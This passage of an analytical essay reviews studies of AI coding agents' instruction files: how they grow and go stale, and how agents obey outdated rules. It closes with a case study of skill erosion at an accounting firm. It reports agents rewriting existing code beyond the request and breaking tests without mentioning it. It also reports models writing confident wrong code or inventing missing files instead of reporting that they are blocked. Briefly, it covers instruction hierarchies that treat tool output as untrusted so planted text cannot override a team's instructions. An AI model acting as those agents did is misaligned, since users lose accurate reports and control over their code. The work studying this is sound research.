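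Pace can't be the whole explanation, because the mattress factory changed constantly and kept strict standards throughout. At both the mattress factory and NUMMI, the people who followed a standard could also get it changed. NUMMI and the old Fremont plant come close to a controlled comparison, because they had the same building, mostly the same workers, and written job designs. At the old plant, people who knew that a design was bad had no way to change it, so they secretly worked around it. Franchise owners and doctors are somewhere in between, because they can depart from the text, but headquarters or an expert panel decides what it contains.

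Permission to revise a rule does little to help people who can't see how well the rule works. The seat installer can see that within a minute. A doctor sees every patient and may still learn almost nothing about the guideline. Suppose it recommends a treatment that helps 60% of patients when another would help 65%. If a doctor tried each on 50 patients, the better treatment would do no better, or worse, about a third of the time. Franchise owners know their own sales but not what they would have sold with the official mix. In both jobs, someone has to pool many people's results to get the evidence, as medical trials do and the franchise researchers did.

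### When an AI agent follows the rule

The pace of change depends on the work. For agents that code invoices, it is probably closer to the pace in the paint industry, and for agents that run experiments, closer to that in photography. Agents can also speed up the change. When they run hundreds of experiments in a couple of days, as Karpathy's did, they can quickly use up the easy improvements, which is part of why the two-point line is out of date. Medical guidelines that last several years might be a poor guide to how long a research rule lasts at that speed, and a scheduled review could miss the change entirely.

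In most set-ups, the agent following a rule doesn't decide whether to change it. Somebody else writes the file, sometimes an administrator far from the work, as at the old Fremont plant but not at NUMMI. The foremen and workers at Fremont quietly replaced bad designs with their own, whereas agents mostly carry out the design they receive. An organization that uses agents therefore knows much better what its procedure really is, as Toyota does, but it loses the unofficial repairs that limited the damage from bad procedures.

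This arrangement isn't technically necessary. An agent can draft a change to its own instructions and attach the evidence, and unlike Romero, it has no spare seconds to protect. The organization decides whether anyone reads the draft. At Yahoo, even the engineers had trouble getting permission to contribute to the skill files.

A franchise chain pays for inspectors and mystery shoppers because people drift from the plan, especially when managers are busy. Agents working from a file need far less checking, so an organization gets the benefits of accurate copying at little cost. But Jensen warns against changing the plan too early on the assumption that people come to understand the business as they run it and can then improve the plan. An agent that begins each session with only the file doesn't build up that understanding.

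Agents see some results of their work but not others. A coding agent that runs a program's tests learns within seconds whether its change broke anything, much like the seat installer. But an assembly worker who repeats a one-minute job hundreds of times a shift can also notice that a hose is always slightly out of reach. An agent without memory of earlier sessions treats each awkward case as if it were the only one. A person or another agent would have to search the logs to find the pattern.

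Even the logs don't help much with the two-point line in the context file, because the line doesn't include an expected time or result to compare them with. Toyota's standard for the seat includes both, so results from an ordinary working day can contradict it.

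## Do AI instruction files go out of date, and does anyone prune them?

The two-point line would do little harm if someone reviewed the team's context file every few months and deleted outdated instructions. Many real context files are under public version control, so researchers can check how often this happens.

In October 2026, Zarzycki checked the 22,854 projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 projects with the most stars. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. About three quarters of directives had no stated reason, but 82.9% of the teams that wrote instructions explained at least one directive. These figures for reasons are approximate because they rely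 on language models' classifications, only 60 of which Zarzycki checked by hand.

In the census, teams had edited 81.8% of the instruction sets since creating them, which looks encouraging for upkeep. They had edited sets that showed signs of being automatically generated about as often as the rest, so they don't seem to leave machine-drafted text alone.

### Most edits add something

Files in other samples seem to be updated less often. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 context files and found that developers had changed 59% to 67% of them in more than one commit, depending on the agent. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), 58.45% of 6,145 files had only the commit that created them. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which nobody had ever modified 73.8% of the files.

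Much of this spread probably comes from differences between the samples. Zarzycki looked only at popular, active projects and treated a project's two files as one set, so an edit to either counted. Many files are also young, with a median age of four months in the *Control Plane* sample. The median file there got 0.4 commits a month. In a comparison limited to files created since the start of 2024, files that tell GitHub which automatic checks to run got 0.75. Teams therefore revise their agents' instructions about half as often as a fairly similar kind of configuration. A file with one commit may still be accurate.

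The content of edits matters more here than their frequency. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 commits made after a file's creation. They labeled 66 as adding instructions, 32 as rewording existing ones, and only 19 as deleting any. Edits tended to come about a day apart for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and about three days apart for GitHub Copilot. They take this as a sign that developers add to the file as they run into new requirements, and they describe the upkeep as active, which seems fair.

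In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) counted section headings that developers added or removed. Additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 topics they tracked. For lists of dos and don'ts, developers added 685 headings and removed 145.

Many of the additions seem to be responses to an agent's mistakes. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 practitioners, 77.78% of whom said they changed rules mainly to correct the AI's errors. They typically added a new prohibition instead of editing an old rule. In the projects' commit records, most changes expanded or enriched the context instead, but those are also additions.

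These edits appear to have an effect. Cai and colleagues checked 160 rule changes and found that the relevant parts of the project complied with the rule 49% of the time before the change and 72% afterwards. Some of that gain is to be expected, because nobody can set out to follow a rule before it is written. Still, the result supports the view that a written method is quick to change once someone decides to change it.

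Adding to one instruction file can also leave another out of date. Dawarich, an open-source location tracker, has an AGENTS.md file that tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier and a CLAUDE.md file that tells them to use Biome instead. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from projects with several instruction files and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. Some of these differences are legitimate, since about half the pairs covered different parts of a project. They also found that one person usually makes nearly all the edits to a file, so any reasons the file leaves out are probably in that person's head.

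### Why deleting an instruction is harder than adding one

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) offers an explanation for this imbalance that starts from what a person has to know to add an instruction and what they have to know to remove one.

Suppose an agent on the invented research team overwrites last week's results. A researcher adds an instruction never to reuse a file name in the results folder. This takes her a minute, and she doesn't write down the reason because it's obvious at the time.

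Eight months later, a colleague wonders whether the team still needs the line. Deleting it to see whether anything breaks could mislead him. Suppose somebody added another line, for tidiness, that requires agents to put the date and time in every file name. Removing either line alone causes no problem, because the other still prevents overwriting. But if he tests each line this way and then deletes both, the team will lose its results again.

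To be certain which lines are unnecessary, he would therefore have to test combinations of them. A file with n instructions has 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten instructions and about 550 billion for 39, the median in Chakrabarti's sample. Even then, an agent may behave well in a test by luck, and he couldn't tell from a failure which missing line would have prevented it. If he knew about the overwritten results, he would only need to check whether results could still be overwritten.

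Nobody tests 550 billion combinations, and most teams would accept much less than certainty, but the calculation shows why leaving the line alone is tempting. If he deletes it and something breaks, it will be his fault. If he keeps it, the harm of one more line in a long file is small and spread across everyone who uses it.

The last step is that reasons fade. The researcher forgets, or leaves, or an agent wrote the line in a session that it has no memory of. Chakrabarti puts this into a formula for the chance that somebody deletes an instruction at a given commit:

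h(a) = s × e⁻ᵇᵃ

Here a is the instruction's age, counted in commits to the file, s is the chance that someone who knows the reason for the instruction will find it unnecessary when they consider it, and b is the rate at which people lose track of the reason. Chakrabarti fitted this to real files and got s = 0.072 and b = 0.222, so the chance of deletion halves about every three commits. It falls from 5.8% when the instruction is one commit old to 0.8% when it is ten commits old.

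If a team adds one instruction per commit and the chance of deletion stays at 5.8%, every instruction is eventually deleted, and the file levels off at about 17 instructions. If the chance falls as in the formula, about three quarters of all instructions are never deleted, and the file has about 76 after 100 commits and keeps growing.

### What happened to a quarter of a million instructions

Chakrabarti obtained these estimates by splitting every version of the context files in 1,867 public projects into single instructions, then tracking each of the 247,694 instructions from the commit that added it until somebody removed it or the record ended. On average, a file ended up with 226% more instructions than it started with. Excluding wholesale rewrites, the average commit added a net 4.7 instructions.

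The typical file grew much less than the 226% average, though. The median file with more than one version grew by about a fifth, the median project gained seven instructions, and 26.6% of projects ended with fewer instructions than they started with. Some files must have grown enormously to raise the average that high, and Chakrabarti's claim that instruction files grow "without bound" fits those files better than the others.

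People removed about 125,000 instructions in all, but 67.2% of these went in wholesale rewrites, meaning commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and almost a third left the file empty. Developers mentioned that the file had become too long or needed trimming in only 5% of the messages for these commits, and never said that it had stopped working.

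A rewrite could remove a rule like the two-point line, but probably without anybody deciding that the rule was wrong. It would remove good rules too. Of the later edits that restated an instruction once in the file, 60% brought back something a rewrite had removed. In 52 files with long enough records, the number of instructions fell by 73.1% at the first rewrite and then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before. This growth was faster in percentage terms, as Chakrabarti says, but it meant fewer new instructions per commit than before because the files were by then about a quarter of their former size.

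Chakrabarti found that between rewrites, people were less likely to delete an instruction the older it was. This finding bears most directly on lock-in. If people mainly deleted instructions because the facts had changed, they would delete old instructions faster than new ones, since the facts have had longer to change.

The effect of age remained after Chakrabarti controlled for the file's length, which suggests it isn't just a result of people having less time per instruction in longer files. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which makes sense if people are more likely to remember the reasons for instructions they wrote themselves.

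The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is that bad instructions are deleted early and old ones survive because they are good. Chakrabarti fitted a standard statistical model of this explanation. With one estimation method, it did worse than assuming that age makes no difference. With another, it accounted for 54% of the variation in deletion rates by age, against 66% for the model of fading reasons, which is not a large gap. Some old instructions probably survive on merit, but how many can't be determined from a file's history.

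### An experiment with recorded reasons

Chakrabarti tested the explanation more directly by giving only some maintainers access to the reasons. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of writing requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word count or a ban on commas. Chakrabarti hid the requirements and had AI models try to rediscover them.

In each round, one model wrote a response under the current instructions, and a program checked it against two of the hidden requirements. A second model, the maintainer, received a vague description of the result, such as that the word count was off, and could then add or delete instructions. Each round used a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds, like a new colleague or agent session reading a context file for the first time. In one version, maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction for the next maintainer.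 The model that wrote the responses never saw these comments.

The original requests contained an average of 2.2 instructions. After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, maintainers without comments had built up 6.6, an excess of 211.3% by Chakrabarti's measure. With comments, the excess was 1.4%. Both versions met 44.0% of the requirements the program checked.

By comparison, the original instructions met about 86% of the requirements. Neither group of maintainers made much progress in working out what the requirements were. The comments kept the instructions short without reducing quality, but in this run they didn't improve it either.

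The content of the comments also mattered. In a shorter run, maintainers who wrote free-form notes ended with as much excess as those who wrote none. The comments that worked used a fixed form that recorded the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess about the requirement behind it, and a result that would prove the guess wrong. This is close to Toyota's standard for fitting a seat, which also states an expected result. A line in a context file that just says "because this caused problems before" might do very little.

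Stronger models made the problem worse. Chakrabarti kept the writing model fixed and tested three Anthropic models as the maintainer over 15 rounds. Without comments, the excess was 67.7% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest, about 207% for Sonnet 5, and 571.9% for Opus 5, the strongest. This may be because a more capable model can think of a plausible cause for every failure and writes an instruction for each. Comments removed more excess with stronger maintainers, but they still left Opus 5 with about three times as many instructions as the original requests. An organization that lets a capable agent maintain its own context file shouldn't assume the agent will keep it tidy.

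These results come from small artificial tasks, and Chakrabarti ran the 51-round version and the comparison of models only once each. The hidden requirements never changed, so the experiment shows how unnecessary instructions build up but doesn't measure how long people keep an instruction that used to be right. It is reasonable to infer that outdated instructions persist too, because a maintainer who doesn't know why an instruction is there can't tell that the reason has gone.

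Chakrabarti also tried a version of this on 11 real context files that teams had drastically cut. A model read each project's history from before the cut and wrote down why each instruction seemed to be there. Given these reasons, a second model removed 17.1% of the instructions, compared with 6.0% without them. Agents using the resulting files followed 44.2% of the instructions that the teams had chosen to keep, compared with 37.6% for files pruned without reasons. Surprisingly, agents followed 42.1% of those instructions with the original, uncut files and 37.5% with the teams' own short versions. Shortening a file doesn't in itself improve it, and the teams may have cut some useful instructions.

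### Checking the files against the code

Chakrabarti counted instructions but did not check whether they were true. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, by Ghimire and Damian, checks two kinds of statement that a program can compare with the code: path claims, which give the location of a file or folder, and dependency rules, which forbid one part of a program from importing, or using code from, another.

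Context files in the 3,346 sampled projects contained 41,090 path claims, and the checking program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths. Many of these weren't mistakes, because the path was only an example or belonged to a user's own project. After reviewing a sample by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimated that 2.2% of all path claims were wrong. The rate was 3.5% for the same projects' README files, which are written for people. Slightly more than half of the errors in context files had been there from the start, including references to folders that were planned but never created.

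Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 initially correct path claims for a median of 1.7 months. In that time, 1,151 of them became false because someone moved or deleted the path. Developers fixed 61% of these, usually in the same commit that changed the code. Claims that weren't fixed right away tended to stay wrong. The remaining 39% were still wrong when the study ended, after a median of 59 days.

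Dependency rules were much less accurate. Of the 184 that a program could check, reviewers confirmed that the code already broke 33 (18%) on the day they were written. One project's file tells agents not to import the Go library encoding/json in business code, but the code did so in 107 places both when the rule was new and when the study ended. The program had originally flagged 51 rules as broken from the start, and it still flagged 50 of them at the end.

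Most of these broken rules hadn't gone stale. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file, and the rules described how the team wanted the program to look. Another project's file says not to import MUI, a set of ready-made interface parts, because the team is removing it, and the number of places that use it fell from 132 to 74. The remaining uses break the rule, but the rule is still sensible. However, most such rules don't mention that the old code is an exception, so an agent's instructions conflict with the code it sees.

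New violations were rare. Only four rules held at first and failed later, and Ghimire and Damian confirmed 14 commits that added a violation, out of 7,480 that could have.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, report what looks like a much higher rate of decay. They searched context files for names of functions, files and libraries that were in the code when the team first saved the context file but had since disappeared from the code. They found at least one in 23.0% of 356 projects. For example, the context file for Microsoft's pr-metrics project still mentioned a library called tsyringe that was no longer in the code.

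Most of the difference comes from counting projects instead of references. Only 1.27% of the 18,048 references were stale, and the median affected project had one. With about 51 references per project, that rate would give nearly half of all projects a stale reference if the errors were spread randomly. The actual share, 23.0%, is lower because the errors cluster in some projects. One of the researchers checked 50 of the references flagged as stale and found that only 32 were clearly stale, but the method also misses any reference that a team added after the first version. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a measurement of how common the problem is.

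### Why file names get fixed and rules stay

These studies are fairly consistent if you consider what it takes to notice and repair each kind of mistake. When an agent looks for a file in the wrong folder, it gets an error within seconds. Whoever moved the file knows the correct path and can update the instruction without knowing why it was written. The case for writing down facts like this remains strong.

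The two-point line doesn't name a file or a function, so a program like the one Treude and Baltes used would miss it. No error appears when the line goes wrong, and the file gives no reason for it. By Chakrabarti's formula, after twenty commits, the chance that someone would single it out for deletion in the next one would be less than one in a thousand.

That contrast combines results from different projects, and it compares correcting a false statement with deleting an instruction that may be right. Nobody has measured how long wrong facts and wrong rules last in the same files.

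More importantly, none of these studies measures stale judgments directly. Ghimire and Damian compared statements with code, Treude and Baltes looked for names, and Chakrabarti counted additions and deletions. Treude and Baltes note that even a team's conventions are hard to check by searching the code. To find out how many rules like the two-point line are still right, a researcher would have to repeat the measurements behind a few hundred of them. The expert panels that reviewed medical guidelines did something similar, and it took a great deal of work.

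Rules that people wrote to correct an agent's mistakes might be a good place to start looking for outdated instructions. A newer model may not need a prohibition that an older one did, and a researcher could test this by running the new model with and without the rule. There could be many of these corrective rules if most of the practitioners in Cai's survey are adding them.

Researchers also have little to compare these files with. READMEs provide a baseline for file paths, but no study has followed a team that relied on unwritten rules. Software teams had trouble with rules about program structure long before AI agents. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the known violations after four months.

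Almost all of this evidence comes from public software projects, where every edit leaves a record and tests run automatically. Chakrabarti notes that the results don't cover system prompts or skill files. A hospital's or an insurer's instructions to its AI might well contain fewer file paths and more judgments, and would get less of the automatic checking that keeps file paths accurate. The records are also short. Ghimire and Damian could observe the median context file for 67 days, while many of the medical guidelines stayed valid for years. Most of this data covers too short a period to show a judgment that stays sound for a year and then fails.

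## What do AI agents do when their instructions no longer fit the facts?

In two experiments published in 2026, agents nearly always followed the instructions in their context files. This matters because an outdated line does harm only if agents obey it. If agents checked the code and followed it when the file was wrong, teams could leave their files unpruned with little harm.

### Forty projects with an outdated file

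Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with a few working modules, a test suite that passed, a context file and a request for a new feature. The context file specified one convention, and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify Python's print command for progress messages when every module used Python's logging system. Each feature involved four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds, and the request never mentioned them. For each kind, the file and the code swapped conventions in some projects, so that an agent's general tendency to use logging, for instance, wouldn't skew the result.

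Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, built every feature twice. They followed the file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%, and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time on two kinds of choice: how the program stores money and how it handles configuration. This may be because a new feature that stores amounts differently from the rest of the program can produce wrong totals.

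The agents differed more in what they told the user. Claude Code told the user about the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. One reply listed modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were wrong. Codex mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The projects' original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when Xu and Wu restored them.

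Xu and Wu then repeated the whole experiment with one sentence added to the user's own instruction file. The added sentence told the agent to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Neither agent rewrote existing code, both reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and the tests passed every time, up from 89.4% of the time.

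The sentence worked so well partly because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. In real projects, the code is sometimes out of date instead. The team that told agents not to import MUI, for instance, still used it in 74 places. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence would presumably keep using MUI. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether a team has abandoned a rule or hasn't finished applying it, so asking agents to report conflicts may be the safer part of the sentence.

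### How wrong can a file be before it is worse than none?

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a project with a document of ten engineering rules. The existing code contradicted either four of the rules or all ten. In 39 trials, agents followed the document over the code on every decision where the two conflicted.

To test whether the agents were following the document or just writing sensible code that happened to agree with it, Mohammadi and colleagues also ran trials in which the document required the worse practice and the existing code used the better one. The agents still followed the document. They even did money calculations in floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents.

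Mohammadi and colleagues then compared three conditions, with ten trials per condition and 3,385 decisions in total. Agents chose the better practice 100% of the time when the standard was correct, 33% when they had no standard and only the code to learn from, and 0% when the standard required the worse practice. They conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place.

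That advice suits a file that is wrong throughout, but most outdated files are only partly wrong. Suppose a file has eight correct rules and two wrong ones, and each rule affects a separate set of decisions. Agents would choose the better practice 80% of the time with the file and 33% without it. By these figures, a file is worth keeping if more than a third of its rules are right. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and one wrong rule about money could easily do more harm than eight correct rules about naming do good.

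The 33% result is also good evidence for writing practices down. Agents adopted the better practice only a third of the time when it was in the code but nobody had described it in words.

### Why the file outranks the code

Xu and Wu attribute this behavior to a combination of sensible decisions. Developers write descriptions of their code as commands because they want agents to act on them. Agent software delivers the context file as an instruction because a team's conventions would otherwise have little force. Ranking tool output below instructions protects agents from planted text.

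*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how this ranking works at OpenAI. System messages come first, followed by messages from developers, users and, because they are untrusted, tools. The model starts with every possible response and narrows the choice by applying each source's instructions in that order. If an instruction would rule out every remaining response, the model ignores it. So if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

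Evidence against a rule usually reaches the model through a tool, just as a stranger's text does. Training that keeps a stranger's text from overriding a team's instructions may therefore lead the model to give too little weight to the team's own evidence.

This explanation is plausible but not established. The ranking settles conflicts between instructions, and code that uses logging isn't an instruction. Under OpenAI's first Model Spec, as quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models were to treat instructions inside tool output as information by default, but that doesn't imply discounting information that was never an instruction. The success of the added sentence fits Xu and Wu's account, but it could also mean that the agent simply prefers explicit requests to implicit examples.

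A further difficulty is that agents in the earlier experiment followed a standard that presumably also reached the model as tool output. Mohammadi and colleagues kept it in an ordinary project file, which the tasks told agents to reread. Perhaps agents treat a document as authoritative when they are told to consult it, but Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open. A follow-up experiment could narrow it down by putting the same rule in a context file for some agents and, for others, in a file they come across without being told to read it.

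### Agents also forget

Agents aren't always this obedient. For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with older models. Most sessions included a context file with an instruction to begin every function with a particular comment. The main model complied for roughly 60% to 68% of functions, depending on the set-up, while no agent added the comment without the file. There was no detectable difference when the file was 20 times longer or when a second file forbade comments inside functions.

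Compliance tended to fall as a session went on. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% on average with each additional function, though the pattern varied a lot between tasks. In sessions where the agent omitted the comment at least once, the first omission typically came at the fourth function. Agents explicitly acknowledged the instruction in about a tenth of sessions, but in those sessions they still left the comment off 28% of the functions.

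Forgetting is a poor way to correct a wrong rule, because agents would forget good rules just as often. If the invented research team's agents forgot the two-point threshold a third of the time, they would keep about a third of the real one-point gains, but also a third of the changes that gained a point by luck. Nobody would learn that the threshold was too high.

### What do teams gain from the files?

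Since agents carry out wrong rules so readily, it matters how much correct ones help. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. Context files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files generated by AI lowered it by 2%. Either difference could be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised costs by 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

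The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that Codex's median running time was 28.6% lower and its median output 16.6% shorter with a context file. They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the file. They reviewed 50 of the results to check that the agent had made a serious attempt, but they didn't evaluate whether the code was correct.

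Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran agents 288 times on tasks from three projects to try to reconcile these results. With a context file, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6%, while Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. In the near misses, Khatri found that the agents had usually lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. For example, one agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired but wrote code that tried again after a failure, a mistake that project facts in a context file wouldn't have prevented.

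With so few tasks, Khatri's design had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, so it can't rule out a useful effect. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because they used different families of agents. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and it took more steps and cost more with a context file. The choice of tasks and projects may matter more. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per run with the file and 3.7 times without it. Such a warning saves time only in projects with slow test suites.

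These studies mostly measured success by whether tests passed, but a team may care just as much about whether people can still understand the code a year later. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined how code changed in 509 open-source projects after they adopted coding agents. Its main comparison covers projects that had not used AI coding tools before. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in projects without any shared AI configuration and by 27% in projects with some. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 24% and 14%, respectively. Both groups also made changes more often, but code quality declined more in the projects without configuration.

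The files may have restrained the agents directly, or given each team a shared reference for working with them. But careful teams may simply be more likely to write such files, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Only 3.8% of the configured projects in the main comparison had committed their first file before the month they adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that this timing probably makes the gap look too small, since some teams would have written files in response to quality problems. It could also make the gap look too large, if teams whose projects were going well had more time to write files.

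Xu and Wu cite a figure from another part of this research, which found that nobody had ever modified 73.8% of the files in company repositories. The two findings together don't establish that a file helps even if nobody maintains it, because the 441 company repositories are a separate sample from the open-source projects, and the month-by-month quality comparison ends six months after adoption. A rule that is sound for a year and then goes wrong would still look beneficial in that comparison.

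### Noticing, reporting and acting

An agent can notice that a rule conflicts with the facts without telling anyone, and it can report the conflict without changing what it does. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code usually noticed and reported the conflict but still followed the instruction file. Codex usually followed the file and reported nothing, though it may still have noticed the conflict. In 20 runs it replaced the old convention, which it could hardly have done without finding it, but in 18 of those runs its final reply didn't mention the conflict.

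Reporting a conflict can matter a great deal even when the agent keeps following the outdated instruction. Suppose someone at a company reads one final reply in 20 and looks into any conflict it mentions. If agents report a conflict as often as Claude Code did, this person has about a 92% chance of learning of it within 50 runs. At Codex's rate, the chance is about 6%. The two agents followed the file almost equally often, but the outdated line would probably last much longer at a company that used Codex. The wording of the report matters too, because someone who reads that the modules "go against CLAUDE.md" may correct the modules instead of the outdated line.

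How readily agents report a problem also depends on the model. In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues removed every fact the agents needed for a task. Anthropic's Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, and Sonnet did so in two of eight. GPT-5 in Codex never did, and wrote confident but wrong code each time. Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, made up the missing file in three of eight. The samples are small, and the test involved missing facts rather than wrong rules, but a company's choice of model may well affect how often it learns of problems.

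Following a rule while reporting the conflict may be the best thing an agent can do. Workers at NUMMI kept to the current standard until the plant changed it, and most of them suggested changes every year. An agent that dropped a rule whenever the evidence seemed to contradict it would be easier for an outsider to mislead, and would sometimes mistake luck for evidence, which the two-point line was meant to prevent. But NUMMI had people who dealt with the suggestions, while an unattended agent's report may end up in a log that nobody opens.

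### From coding conventions to judgments

In both experiments, the agents could see the conflict by comparing a written rule with a few lines of code. The evidence against the two-point rule is in the pooled results, not in any code. A single one-point gain doesn't contradict the rule, because the rule assumes that gains of this size come from luck. To find the conflict, an agent whose task was only to judge today's run would have to open the log, collect the small gains and ask whether luck could explain so many of them. Claude Code reported almost every conflict between the file and the code, but it would probably miss this one much more often.

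The added sentence wouldn't help, because it is an instruction to follow existing code and there is none. A team could instead tell its agents to trust repeated measurements over any threshold in the file. But somebody would have to decide how many measurements are enough, and that judgment can also go out of date.

Xu and Wu suggest that model makers train models to check descriptions of code against the code itself, while still following rules such as running the tests before a commit. This would help with the React version at Supabase. But the two-point line is worded as a rule, so a model trained this way might well keep following it.

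A model that understood why the team set the threshold would be more likely to notice the problem. Askell and colleagues write that they usually want Claude to understand its situation so well that it could construct the rules itself. For the two-point threshold, that would mean calculating a new one from how much scores now vary. Current models can easily do the arithmetic, but the question is whether they would do it unasked when explicitly told to use two points.

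None of these experiments tested how agents handle an outdated judgment. A researcher could give agents the team's context file and a log of twenty small gains, and tell only half of them how the team chose the bar, then count how many agents mention the pattern and how many keep the next small gain. Agents would probably obey an outdated judgment at least as often as an outdated convention, because they would see less evidence against it, and they would probably report it less often.

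## Do people lose the skill needed to notice that a rule is wrong?

If agents tend to obey an outdated judgment and seldom report it, a person has to notice the problem. On the invented research team, someone would have to look at a year of rejected one-point gains and realize that luck can't explain so many. The fourth step in the argument for lock-in is that people who no longer do the work lose the ability to notice such a pattern.

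The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in her 1983 paper on industrial automation, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand well enough to specify. The human operator has to do the rest, watch the machine, and take over when it goes wrong. These are the hardest parts of the job, and automation takes away the daily practice of running the plant that used to prepare operators for them. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so later operators can't be expected to have the same skills.

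A researcher may forget how much scores vary, and a new recruit may never learn it. A researcher who does know may still stop looking at the scores because the agents' summaries have always seemed fine. Someone who has stopped checking can start again, and someone who has forgotten can probably relearn with practice, but the recruit needs a teacher, who may have left by then.

### An accounting firm that forgot how to handle depreciation

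*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm where all of this happened. The firm, called AccComp in the paper, is a Northern European accounting company with nearly 1,000 employees. Some of them keep track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. The work is awkward because a company's accounts and its tax return may write off the same asset at different speeds. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, and in the first year the accounts write off €10,000 and the tax return €25,000. Somebody has to record and track the €15,000 difference. Otherwise the figures eventually stop matching, and after several years it is hard to find out why.

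In 2008, AccComp introduced software that did nearly all of this. Accountants entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and the software calculated the rest. It produced a report that looked like the official tax form and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. It could show how it had processed the data, and its maker updated it quickly whenever the law changed. AccComp appointed one accountant as its "key user", who went to outside training and taught the others.

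For seven years the software worked without fault. In 2015, managers decided to replace it because they wanted one standard system for the whole firm. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to doing much of the work in Excel. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax office and clients started asking about mismatches in balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the accountants hadn't realized that the old software had been doing this or that it needed to be done. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's numbers, and AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker to reconstruct them.

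Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, had plenty of experience with fixed assets but now felt unsure how to do the task. Amy and Mary, who had joined the department at about the time the software arrived, had never learned it in detail. The accountants had also stopped examining the software's reports before sending them to the tax office, and when the office had questions, Mary pasted in the suggested answers.

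Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this with a model of feedback loops. Accountants can make burdensome work easier by doing it attentively and getting better at it, which takes time, or by leaving it to the software, which brings relief at once. Relying on the software starts two vicious circles. Because the software never fails, the accountants become complacent and pay less attention, so their skills decline. Doing the work themselves would now be harder, which makes the software even more attractive. Meanwhile, the firm gets more done with the same staff, so managers see no reason to insist on training, and the accountants pay still less attention.

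Neither the staff nor the managers noticed, because they judged by results and the results were good. Amy said she had "no worries whatsoever". The accountants rarely used the explanation function, though knowing it was there may have made them more willing to rely on the software. Managers encouraged them to attend outside training but didn't require it, and never assessed their skills. Carol, who ran the department and knew the work well, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and was surprised to be told that they came from the software's report.

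The accountants slowly recovered their skills. They studied tax rules, the software's manual and old client files, and worked through example cases together. Managers made training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. Nobody had tested the accountants before or while they used the software, so the evidence that they lost skills comes from 25 interviews with 16 people. The loops are the researchers' interpretation of what those people remembered.

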